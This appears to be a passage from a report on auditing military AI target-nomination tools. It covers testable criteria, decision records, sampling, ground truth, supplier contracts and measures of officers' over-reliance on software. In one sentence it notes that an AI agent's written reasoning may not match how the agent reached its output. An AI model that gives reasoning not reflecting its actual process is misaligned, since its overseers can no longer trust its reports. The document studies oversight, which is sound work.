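The US ethical principles are the least specific of these sources. In 2020 the Department of Defense committed itself to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2021 it added six tenets for applying these principles. The secretary's January 2026 strategy changed the emphasis. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, Responsible AI now means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An auditor must therefore judge a decision against the policy in force when it was made.

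Turning principles into requirements takes further work. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department about one AI use case each, and that in four cases officials said no requirements matched the tenets. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

Allies' policies on human control are equally hard to test. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with Britain's "meaningful human control". Auditors can't test a system against either phrase until someone defines "appropriate" or "meaningful" for a particular task. The American phrase also comes from a directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it may not apply to software that only advises.

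### Making "traceable" testable

"Traceable" has at least three meanings in these documents. In the US principle, it means that staff understand the technology and that its methods, data and documentation can be audited. GAO uses "traceability" for a record of what monitoring found and what the agency corrected. In JSP 936, it means the link from a requirement to the software that fulfils it, and the ministry admits that machine learning often breaks this link. A system could be traceable in one sense but not the others. None of the three clearly guarantees a record of what the officer saw, which an investigator of the lorry strike would need.

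A testable criterion states what the auditor will examine, what it must contain and how much is enough. For a nomination tool, it might read:

*For every nomination that an officer accepted, the command can produce within two working days the source imagery, the model version, the label and confidence score on the screen, the officer's identity and the time of acceptance.*

The auditor can choose 60 accepted nominations at random and ask the command for their records. Even one irretrievable record counts as a failure. If the command produces all 60, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of all the records are missing. The report should state this uncertainty, since the result does not prove that every record exists.

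A criterion must also be possible to meet. JSP 936 accepts that nobody may be able to explain in human terms why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. If the auditor demanded an explanation for every detection, almost every modern detector would fail and the ministry would learn little. The command can, however, record the output and what the officer did with it.

Making a principle testable also narrows it. A command could meet the criterion by keeping complete records, yet fail to meet the US principle because its officers did not understand the tool's weaknesses. The auditor should state which part of the principle the criterion leaves out, and either add a criterion for that part or report it as untested.

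### Attacking an assurance case

An assurance case helps an auditor because it requires the project team to write down why they think the system is good enough. The auditor can then test the claim, the evidence and the argument separately. Kapusta and colleagues propose one overall claim for every military AI system: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Smaller claims support this one.

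Suppose the team behind a nomination tool claims that officers will reject its wrong nominations. The auditor might find any of these faults:

- **An unsupported claim.** The case states that training has made officers suitably sceptical, but cites no test of how they behave afterwards.
- **Irrelevant evidence.** The case cites a test in which the detector found 94 per cent of vehicles in desert imagery. The figure may be correct, but it describes the detector and not the officers, and the command may be fighting in a city.
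- **A missing argument.** In a trial, officers rejected most of the errors that testers had planted. They had ten minutes for each nomination, but in operations they have less than one. The trial is relevant, but the team has given no reason to expect the same result under pressure.

The overall claim covers only the defined scope, so it gives no assurance about a command that uses the tool for something else. The scope is harder to define for an AI agent, which may take steps that nobody listed in advance. The auditor should ask who decided which risks were acceptable, and whether that person knew the error rate.

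Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders are sufficiently confident in the claim and have accepted the assurance case. But stakeholders can be confident for bad reasons and accept an unsound case, especially if the developers chose all the evidence. The auditor should ask for every test of the system, including those the case does not cite, and look for results that contradict the claim.

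### Criteria for a target-nomination tool

Kapusta and colleagues set no pass marks for particular systems, and neither JSP 936 nor the GAO framework gives error rates for targeting tools. An auditor who set pass marks alone would be doing part of management's job. It is better to take them from the system's requirements, the legacy system's measured performance or the ministry's public claims, and to ask the ministry to comment on them before testing starts. If the ministry has never decided how many errors it will tolerate, the auditor should report that as a finding.

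The following table is an illustration. The tool is imaginary and the thresholds are invented.

| Criterion | Evidence | Threshold | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right authority approved this use of the tool | Risk assessment, signed approval, date of first operational use | Approval came before first use and covers the present use | Any operational use before approval or outside its terms |
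| The command can reconstruct accepted nominations | Records for 60 nominations chosen at random | All 60 complete within two working days | One record that staff cannot complete |
| Officers verify each target with a source independent of the tool | Target files, system logs and interviews for the same 60 | An independent source in every case, or a written reason why none was feasible | One case with neither |
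| The tool nominates no more wrong targets than the legacy system | Experts' review of nominations from both, without knowing which system made them | 95 per cent confidence that the tool's error rate is at most one percentage point higher, both overall and in towns | The data cannot rule out a larger increase, or no baseline exists |
| The command tests each new model version before using it | Version history and dated test reports | A test under local conditions for every version | Operational use of an untested version |

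The fourth criterion covers towns separately because an overall average can hide a rise in errors there. JSP 936 allows a project to aim for performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to the existing targets. A tool could meet that standard by making fewer errors in open country but more in towns, where each error is likely to harm more civilians.

Staff can also meet the third criterion without serving its purpose. If the software displays an intercept beside every nomination, officers may cite it without reading it, or the tool may already have used it to produce the label. The auditor should use interviews and logs to check whether officers opened the second source and whether it was independent.

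The auditor should report the five results separately rather than average them into a score, because four passes do not make up for officers who verify nothing. The auditor should also explain each failure. For example, if the command kept no usable figures for the legacy system, the tool fails the fourth criterion even if it is excellent. The auditor should then report that the ministry cannot show whether targeting improved, without suggesting that the tool made it worse.

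## Collecting the evidence: decision records, samples and ground truth

An auditor can apply these criteria only if somebody collected the evidence while the tool was in use. If nobody logged which model version labelled the lorry or what the officer saw on the screen, full legal access to the command's files will not help. Before a system enters service, the ministry has to decide what to record, and it should ask its auditors what they will need.

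### What a decision record should contain

A decision record holds the facts that an outsider needs in order to reconstruct one decision and judge it. For the lorry, it might contain these invented entries:

| Part of the record | Entry for the lorry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Drone video from 14:02, an intercept from that morning, a no-strike entry 11 days old | Whether the data was recent enough |
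| Versions | The detector, the map software and any language model in use | Which test results apply |
| Output and confidence | "Missile launcher", 0.87 | Whether high scores go with correct labels |
| Display and viewing time | A copy of the screen; video open for 40 seconds | Whether the officer could have noticed an error |
| Action and reason | Accepted at 14:09, "matches intercept" | Whether the reason agrees with the evidence |
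| Approver | Name, role, legal authority and the summary on the approver's screen | Whether the right person decided, and on what information |
| Outcome | Struck at 14:31; later reports on the load and on civilian harm | Whether the label was right |

A detection scored at 0.87 has an 87 per cent chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated. To check this, the auditor can calculate what share of all detections scored between 0.85 and 0.90 were correct. Viewing time is also imperfect evidence, since an officer may have had the video open for 40 seconds while talking on the radio.

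*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) says that many systems log enough to repeat a decision but too little to judge it. With the same video and model, a technician could reproduce the lorry's label, but that would not show whether a newer image was available or whether the model suited the terrain.

The evidence is often scattered as well. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules the software applied to it, the links between systems, and the human part of the decision. Solozobov proposes a single record that holds all four, but supports the proposal with published performance figures rather than a trial in a military command.

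In one existing format from the survey, taken from a battle management system, each message lists the earlier messages it was based on, so an auditor can work back from a target to the original sensor data. This works only if every algorithm uses the same message system, and a phone call between two analysts would leave a gap in the record. An easier first step is to give each target nomination one identification number that every system stores, and to synchronise the systems' clocks.

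Auditors need longer records for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the tools an agent used, the plans it rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved. An agent's written reasoning may not match how it reached its output, so the auditor should compare that reasoning with the logged actions.

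The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires documents and images to be labelled if AI helped to produce them. Without the label, an officer might treat an AI-written summary as independent confirmation of the detection it summarises.

Programme offices may not build such records unless someone requires them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Department of Defense's software acquisition pathway to a hypothetical targeting programme. It found extensive policy on human oversight, but no document dedicated to it among the pathway's core planning papers. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually give buyers something to cite. The German engineering association VDE says the standard covers human oversight as well as errors and normal operation. It was still a final draft in June 2026, according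 to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

### Whether the source data was reliable

A complete record of the lorry decision could still contain a wrong no-strike entry, so auditors also have to check how data reaches the system. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) is a detailed public example of such a check. It covers Advana, a platform that gathers logistics, readiness and other business data from across the Department of Defense. Advana's users, like Maven's, rely on data from systems that other organisations run, although Advana is not a targeting system.

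Advana had 437 source systems. The auditors left out 50 financial ones, which accounting firms already audit, and tested 20 controls over the connections to the other 387. They found five of the controls ineffective. The office that runs Advana:

- had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the 387 systems
- had no platform-wide checks that incoming data was accurate and complete
- did not automatically tell the owners of source systems when a transfer failed
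- had given 26 of 29 privileged users access on the basis of inadequate forms

Officials said they had not thought the requirements applied to every source system, and they also blamed staff shortages and turnover. The Department said it agreed with at least seven of the 12 recommendations, but the inspector general considered only two of its responses adequate and left the other ten recommendations unresolved.

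The inspector general wanted a banner to warn users that Advana's data might be inaccurate or incomplete. The Department acknowledged that the source systems contained such data but refused to add the banner, arguing that data quality was the responsibility of each system's data managers and users. They may well be the right people to correct errors, but users of a decision-support system cannot allow for weaknesses they don't know about. A targeting map could at least show the age of each no-strike entry beside it.

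The auditors found weak controls, but they did not test the accuracy of the data or of Advana's outputs, so they did not establish that any decisions were wrong. They also found few examples of senior leaders routinely using the non-financial data. The audit is not evidence that Maven has the same faults, but it is a good reason to look for them. The US Department of War's *Other Information*, which accompanies its financial statements, lists interface controls among the weaknesses that auditors found across the Department. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the Department plans a separate War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence. Its designers could build in the checks that Advana lacked.

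Automatic checks can reject a coordinate with a missing digit, but not a complete coordinate for the wrong house. An auditor of targeting software should therefore trace data in both directions. The auditor starts from a sampled decision, follows the no-strike entry back to its source, and compares the two to find any changes made on the way. The auditor then picks 20 buildings that the source recently added and checks whether and when each appeared on the targeting map, which reveals entries that never arrived.

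### Protecting and keeping the records

After a bad strike, the people with most reason to alter a record may also have access to it. A common protection is a hash chain, in which software calculates a short code (a hash) from each entry and includes it in the next. If someone later changes the recorded time at which an officer accepted a lorry as a target, the entry will no longer match its hash, which reveals the change.

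A person who controlled the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the end of the chain. The command should therefore send the latest hash to an outside office, such as the inspector general's, at least once a day. The hash should be easier to share than the log because it does not contain the entry. A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it, or that staff recorded every decision. The auditor can look for omissions by comparing the log with records that other people keep, such as aircraft weapon-release logs.

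Retention periods vary widely. Solozobov notes that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to keep logs from high-risk civilian systems for at least six months. The Act exempts military systems, but six months would be too short for them anyway. For example, the joint evaluation of Maven took about 17 months from announcement to completion, and the Advana auditors, who started in July 2024, used transfer logs that went back to August 2023.

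The UK Ministry of Defence's *Records management policy* requires a review of records before they are 20 years old. Staff may destroy material of no historical value once they no longer need it, so a log may not last that long. A ministry should set a specific retention period for decision records, long enough to cover its audit cycle, and suspend deletion as soon as an audit or investigation begins. To save storage, it can keep the video clip that the officer saw and discard the rest of the flight footage.

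### The burden on users

Record-keeping takes time that officers may not have. An article on The Cove describes a commander who must judge an AI-derived target recommendation within 90 seconds. Spending 20 seconds typing a reason would use more than a fifth of that time. Software should automatically capture as much as it can, including the versions in use, what the screen showed and the times. People should supply only what the software cannot capture, chiefly their reasons.

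Solozobov suggests three levels of record: basic data for every decision, more context for those that cross some threshold, and full evidence for the most serious. This suits civilian systems that make thousands of decisions a second. A targeting command makes far fewer, so it can automatically record each one in full and vary only the written explanation it requires. Officers might explain every decision about a target near civilians and a random tenth of the rest. They could write these explanations after the urgent work but before the end of the shift, while they still remember their reasons.

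The form can also influence the decision. If officers have to explain rejections but can accept with one click, accepting becomes the easier choice. The form should require the same effort either way.

### How many decisions to examine

Auditors rarely have time to examine every decision, so they draw a random sample. Suppose they examine *n* decisions and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that one randomly chosen decision is sound is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate consistent with the clean sample at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor sets this probability to 5 per cent:

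(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of 5 per cent the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean cases. The last column below applies each rate to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the war with Iran.

| Clean cases | Rules out failure rates above | Failures at that rate in 13,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 1,300 |
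| 59 | 5% | 650 |
| 299 | 1% | 130 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 13 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 59 is therefore weak reassurance about a large campaign. An auditor can use a sample that size to detect a badly broken process, but not to show that grave errors are rare.

If the sample contains one failure, the auditor needs 93 cases, rather than 59, to rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent. The auditor should decide in advance how many cases to examine and how many failures to allow. It is not legitimate to examine 59 cases, find a failure and keep adding cases until the result looks acceptable.

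The formula also holds only if failures are independent and the auditor recognises each one. Sixty nominations from one night shift may all depend on the same outdated map, in which case they provide little evidence about other nights. If reviewers notice only 80 per cent of failures, 59 apparently clean cases rule out failure rates above about 6 per cent, not 5.

The sample must come from a complete list, and the auditor should choose the cases, because a military command that could choose its own 59 cases would probably offer its best ones. DoW Office of Inspector General staff watched Advana's operators extract the data the office needed, and the staff also read the queries to make sure nothing relevant was missing. An auditor of Maven could do the same for a list of nominations.

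### When to oversample grave decisions

A simple random sample contains few rare decisions. If 200 of a month's 10,000 nominations were in towns, a random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If all six were sound, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above 39 per cent in towns, where a mistake is likely to kill the most civilians.

It would be better to sample the two groups separately, with 59 cases from towns and 241 from elsewhere. Suppose the auditor finds six failures among the town cases and five among the others, giving failure rates of about 10 per cent and 2 per cent. Dividing all 11 failures by 300 cases would give an overall rate of 3.7 per cent, which is too high because town cases are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its share of all nominations gives 2.2 per cent. The report should give the separate rates as well.

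Where a category is both grave and small, such as strikes that needed a minister's approval, the auditor should examine every case.

### The missing half of the ground truth

To count a nomination as wrong, the auditor needs ground truth, the best available record of what was really there. Commands check outcomes mainly for the targets they strike. In this invented example, a detector flags 100 vehicles as missile launchers:

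| What happened | Vehicles | Actual launchers | Does the command usually find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged, officers accepted, aircraft struck | 80 | 76 | Often |
| Detector flagged, officers rejected | 20 | 10 | Rarely |
| Detector never flagged | Unknown | 50 | Almost never |

The detector missed 50 of the 136 launchers, or 37 per cent, and half of the officers' rejections were mistakes. Neither problem can be found from strike records alone, so the command, which sees 76 correct strikes out of 80, may announce that the system is 95 per cent accurate.

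Even the first row may be unreliable, because damage assessments can repeat the original mistake. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft warns that past US strikes in Pakistan and Yemen sometimes targeted men because of their age and where they lived, and that AI trained on those campaigns could repeat the error. Auditors can look for records containing this error in a model's training data, and should keep them out of their own ground truth so that they don't mark a repeated mistake as correct.

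Blind re-review is the most practical remedy. Two experienced analysts who had no part in the decision examine the original material separately, without seeing the software's label, the officer's choice or the result of the strike. A third analyst settles disagreements. The auditor should include some cases with a known answer to measure how often the reviewers are wrong. Reviewers usually have more time than the officer had, so the auditor can use their answer to establish what the vehicle was but not to judge whether the officer was careless.

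The sample should include rejected nominations. For some of them, the command could keep a drone overhead longer or task another sensor, if this does not divert aircraft from urgent work. To find targets that the software never flagged, analysts can search randomly chosen areas of imagery and label every vehicle themselves. This is slow, but it is the only way to know how much the detector misses.

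Blind review cannot correct errors caused by imagery that misleads every reviewer, such as imagery of a good decoy. To find these errors, the auditor needs intelligence from a source that neither the software nor the officers used, such as captured documents or an inspection on the ground. If captured documents list 40 launchers and the software flagged 30 of them, it found roughly 75 per cent of all the launchers. The true figure may be lower if the documents also omit the best-hidden launchers. Reports from hospitals, journalists and aid organisations can supply evidence of civilian harm that aerial video lacks.

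Some cases will remain uncertain. If reviewers find 50 of 59 nominations correct and cannot determine whether the other nine are, the error rate in the sample is between zero and 15 per cent. Excluding those nine would make the error rate appear to be zero.

### What the contract has to secure

Auditors can often see the supplier's evidence only if the contract provides for it, and staff on several US programmes discovered this late. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Maven work at NGA. The sample gives examples of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur.

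NGA officials told GAO that the Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. The officials found they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables, and are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They held a two-day meeting on data rights but still wanted more training.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency had similar trouble with two civilian tools. It could not share the output of a damage-assessment model with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the necessary rights. For the other tool, it used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the supplier to test the software after the award. Officials also knew that the damage model confused different types of dwelling, but they did not document what they had told the supplier, so an auditor who read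 only the files would have missed the problem.

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. They want ministries to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods. They also distinguish demanding assurances from verifying them, for which a ministry needs its own experts or trusted outside evaluators. Britain has begun to build this capacity with its AI Model Arena, a pilot platform that tests models against the Ministry of Defence's own benchmarks.

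Four clauses matter most to an auditor:

| Clause | What the supplier agrees to | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit access | Give the ministry's auditors and their specialists logs, test results and interviews with staff | Auditors see only what the ministry already holds |
| Data rights | Let the ministry keep, export and share decision records and outputs | The ministry has to ask the supplier's permission to show auditors its own decisions |
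| Version notices | Announce each model change in advance and keep the old version | Nobody can tell which model labelled the lorry |
| Test access | Provide a separate copy that evaluators can run on their own data | The ministry depends on the supplier's results |

The supplier should not see the test data in advance, because it could tune the model to those examples. White House purchasing guidance, which GAO summarises, makes the same point and adds that the data should resemble what the system will meet in use. The guidance exempts national security systems, so an auditor could recommend the practice for targeting software but not cite the guidance as binding.

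The clauses must also cover subcontractors. A right to inspect Palantir's logs for Maven, for example, would not necessarily include a right to know when a company that supplies Maven's language models changed one of them. This is a particular risk when a ministry buys AI as a service because, as Goussac and Boulanin note, such suppliers update their products continuously.

Suppliers may charge more for these rights or refuse to disclose commercial secrets. The ministry can offer confidentiality terms and let evaluators run a model without seeing its internal workings. Other transaction agreements, a flexible type of US deal, also require care. They mostly fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules, so the Department would have to negotiate audit access into each one. It used them in July 2025 for awards worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies. These agreements attract firms that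 otherwise avoid government work, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

If an existing contract lacks these clauses, the auditor should ask for voluntary access and record any refusal. The ministry can then demand the missing rights at renewal, when it usually has the most bargaining power.

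## Measuring what the system does to human decisions

An auditor with good decision records and ground truth can tell what officers approved and whether they were right. To establish what the software contributed, the auditor also needs to know what the same officers would have decided in the same situation without it. No log contains this, so the auditor has to estimate it, mainly by comparing officers who saw the software's output with officers who did not.

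### Six effects on a decision

Software can change an officer's decision in at least six ways, even when the officer has formal authority to make it. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not report.

| What changes | How it might affect the lorry decision | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A long queue leaves the officer no time to open the video | Review time per item |
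| Options | The software proposes three ways to strike and none to keep watching | Options generated, shown and rejected per decision |
| Framing | "Missile launcher, 0.87" invites less doubt than "vehicle, possibly a launcher" | Share of officers who decide differently when the same facts appear in other words |
| Dissent | An analyst's doubt never reaches the commander's screen | Disagreement between reviewers who work separately |
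| Responsibility | The analyst expects the commander to check the label, and the commander assumes the analyst did | Share of decisions for which somebody can say they checked |
| Automation bias | The officer accepts a wrong label | Override rate, over-reliance rate and under-reliance rate |

The auditor should report review times separately for routine and high-risk items, because an overall average can hide whether an officer gives difficult cases more attention. An officer who spends 5 seconds on each of 90 routine items and 5 minutes on each of 10 doubtful ones averages 34.5 seconds per item, almost the same as an officer who spends 35 seconds on every item.

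The override rate cannot show whether the software left out options. In classic automation bias, as War on the Rocks (2026) explains, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. Software can also remove options before the commander sees them, which leaves the commander nothing to override. To detect this, the auditor can ask a few planners to work on the same situation without the software and see whether they think of options it never offered. Counting the options is not enough, because ten options may all be versions of the same air strike.

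*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on framing from 62 US military cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed it again, although the facts had stayed the same. The robot and the human adviser had almost equal influence. However, every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

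Analysts' doubts can disappear when staff summarise evidence for their superiors. The NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports to Israel's senior military leaders did not indicate how staff had derived the intelligence. A commander who cannot tell a machine's inference from an analyst's cannot give it less weight. An auditor can list the doubts in analysts' notes for a sample of targets and count how many reached the approver.

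Responsibility is harder to measure because it is partly a feeling. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less guilt about an act they can partly attribute to a machine. The auditor can separately ask everyone who handled a target who was supposed to check the identification. If each person names somebody else, probably nobody checked it.

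### Why agreement rates mislead

Officers can agree with the software 95 per cent of the time and still accept most of its errors, though a ministry may present that figure as a sign of quality. Suppose the software produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. An officer who accepts 88 of the right outputs and 7 of the wrong ones agrees with the software 95 per cent of the time but accepts 70 per cent of its errors.

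That 70 per cent is the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the officer accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the officer rejects, here 2 out of 90. If the officer corrects every wrong output they reject, the officer and the software together get 91 decisions right, compared with 90 for the software alone.

Two other officers could have the same agreement rate and very different results:

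| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 90 | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 10 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 91 | 95 | 85 |

Officer C does harm, because every rejection is a mistake. Officer A helps a little, but only by replacing wrong outputs with right answers. If A rejected three wrong labels but found the correct label for only one of them, the total would fall to 89, and the command would have done better to accept every output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites research showing that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

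Officer A may have made some of the seven accepted errors even without the software, because some of those vehicles may have been decoys good enough to fool any analyst. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking court cases, allows for this by counting over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed wrong advice and unassisted reviewers got the same question right. By that measure, reviewers gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice. An auditor should report both the simple rate, which shows how many of the software's errors get past the officers, and the stricter one, which shows how many mistakes the software introduced.

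People can also die when operators trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification. Too much trust in automation, on the other hand, contributed to the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003. The auditor should keep the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance separate, because missing a launcher harms different people than wrongly striking a lorry.

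### What the experiments found

Researchers have measured reliance on AI in military tasks for only a few years, and most of their participants were civilians or cadets. An early study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave most of them advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people overconfident in AI. However, these are not over-reliance rates, because they count all changes of answer and the advice was sometimes right.

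Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants had ten seconds or less to classify each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. The main analysis used the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

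Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, by a statistical model's estimate, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, which is closer to what an auditor means by over-reliance. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the source had been thoroughly tested (after 8.5 per cent of recommendations) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), and it made little difference whether the source was human.

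The study's figure for under-reliance is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, and conclude that this was much more common than following wrong advice. But only about half of the 516 trials can have contained correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. That seems unlikely, given that they had classified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice. The count more likely includes cadets whose first answer was already correct, so they had nothing to change.

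The experiment also did not test whether cadets would miss something the software failed to report. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The result is an encouraging sign of what training might achieve, but it does not show that training caused the difference.

The largest experiment with military participants points towards distrust of software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from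 software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Comparing how officers treat nominations from software and from people shows which source they favour, but an auditor also needs to know how often they accept the software's wrong nominations. Officers who accepted 70 per cent of wrong nominations from software and 75 per cent from people would appear averse to algorithms, yet they would still approve most of the software's errors.

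Two other studies reached almost opposite results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 civilians a simulated drone task. A robot disagreed with them at random, and they reversed 58 per cent of the identifications it disputed. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before they heard from the robot to 54 per cent when it disagreed. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some films carried AI-style labels, some of them wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on whether the cadets fired correctly, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

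The tasks may explain much of the difference. Holbrook's participants saw each image for less than a second and then had to remember whether a symbol had marked it as hostile. Those who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer. The Australian cadets could watch the person for about 20 seconds and rely on what they saw. People seem more likely to defer when they cannot check for themselves, although military training could also account for some of the difference. An auditor should therefore measure over-reliance separately for outputs that officers can verify, such as a label on clear video, and for those they cannot, such as a score based on thousands of phone records.

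Explanations are not a reliable remedy. They reduced distrust in the Israeli experiment, but accepting more outputs is an improvement only if the outputs are right. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), written analysis from a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on two civilian prediction tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* reviews other research in which explanations that contrasted one answer with another reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. If a supplier says that an explanation feature builds trust, the auditor should ask how it affected the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

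### Planting errors in an exercise

In a seeded-error test, evaluators put outputs they know to be wrong among normal ones and record what officers do. They should run it in an exercise, because an error planted in live targeting could kill someone. For operations, the auditor can check the errors that blind re-review later finds and count how many the officers had accepted.

A good test includes several kinds of error. Evaluators might label a fuel lorry as a missile launcher, leave an old entry on the no-strike map and delete the box around a real launcher. Deleting the box tests whether officers still search the picture themselves, which the West Point experiment could not measure. Evaluators can find realistic examples in records of past failures. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that responsible-AI officers in military units document system flaws and user mistakes.

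To isolate the software's influence, evaluators can prepare three versions of each case, with a correct label, a wrong label and no label, and assign them to officers at random. Suppose 70 per cent of officers approve a strike on a decoy when the software labels it a launcher, and 30 per cent approve it when they see no label. The wrong label then raises the approval rate by 40 percentage points, and the other 30 points are mistakes officers would have made without it.

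The test needs many wrong outputs to estimate over-reliance precisely. If officers accept 7 out of 10 wrong outputs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the over-reliance rate is about 35 to 93 per cent. If they accept 70 out of 100, it narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. When one output in ten is wrong, 100 wrong outputs require 1,000 reviews, perhaps 50 each by 20 officers. The actual intervals will be somewhat wider because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

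Officers would soon notice if evaluators tried to save time by making half the outputs wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A test with too many errors will therefore make officers look more careful than they are. Warning them about errors can have the same effect. The Australian researchers had told their cadets that the labels might be wrong, and suggest that this is one reason the cadets ignored the labels. Evaluators should keep the error rate close to the real one and ask officers afterwards when they began to suspect a test.

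Even if officers do not notice the test, an exercise cannot reproduce the fear that a patrol will come under fire if the launcher survives. Danger might make officers defer to the software or check it more carefully, and the experiments do not show which. The auditor can at least compare review times in the exercise with those in operational logs. If officers took 90 seconds per nomination in the exercise and 20 in the war, the exercise results probably understate over-reliance.

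### Second reviewers and interviews

Besides establishing ground truth, blind review can measure the software's influence if the second officer has the same evidence and as much time as the first. The auditor then counts how often the two officers reach different decisions.

That number means little without a comparison, because competent people disagree even without software. Suppose two officers working without labels disagree on 12 targets in 100, while an officer with labels and one without disagree on 20. The labels have probably changed some decisions, for better or worse. If two officers who both see the labels disagree on only 4, the software has made their decisions more alike. They may be agreeing on correct decisions or sharing the same mistakes, and only ground truth can show which.

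Shared errors also weaken a common safeguard, requiring a second officer's approval. If two officers each accept 30 per cent of wrong nominations and their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent will get past both. If both are misled by the same display, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) warns that a flawed AI can cause such correlated errors across several operators. At least one officer should therefore reach a decision before seeing the software's output.

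Blind review fails if the reviewer can guess the software's output. A target file may exist only because the software nominated the target, so the auditor should mix in cases the software did not nominate. People who have used the software are poor blind reviewers. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors when they later worked without it. Analysts trained on older methods are a better choice, as long as the command still has some.

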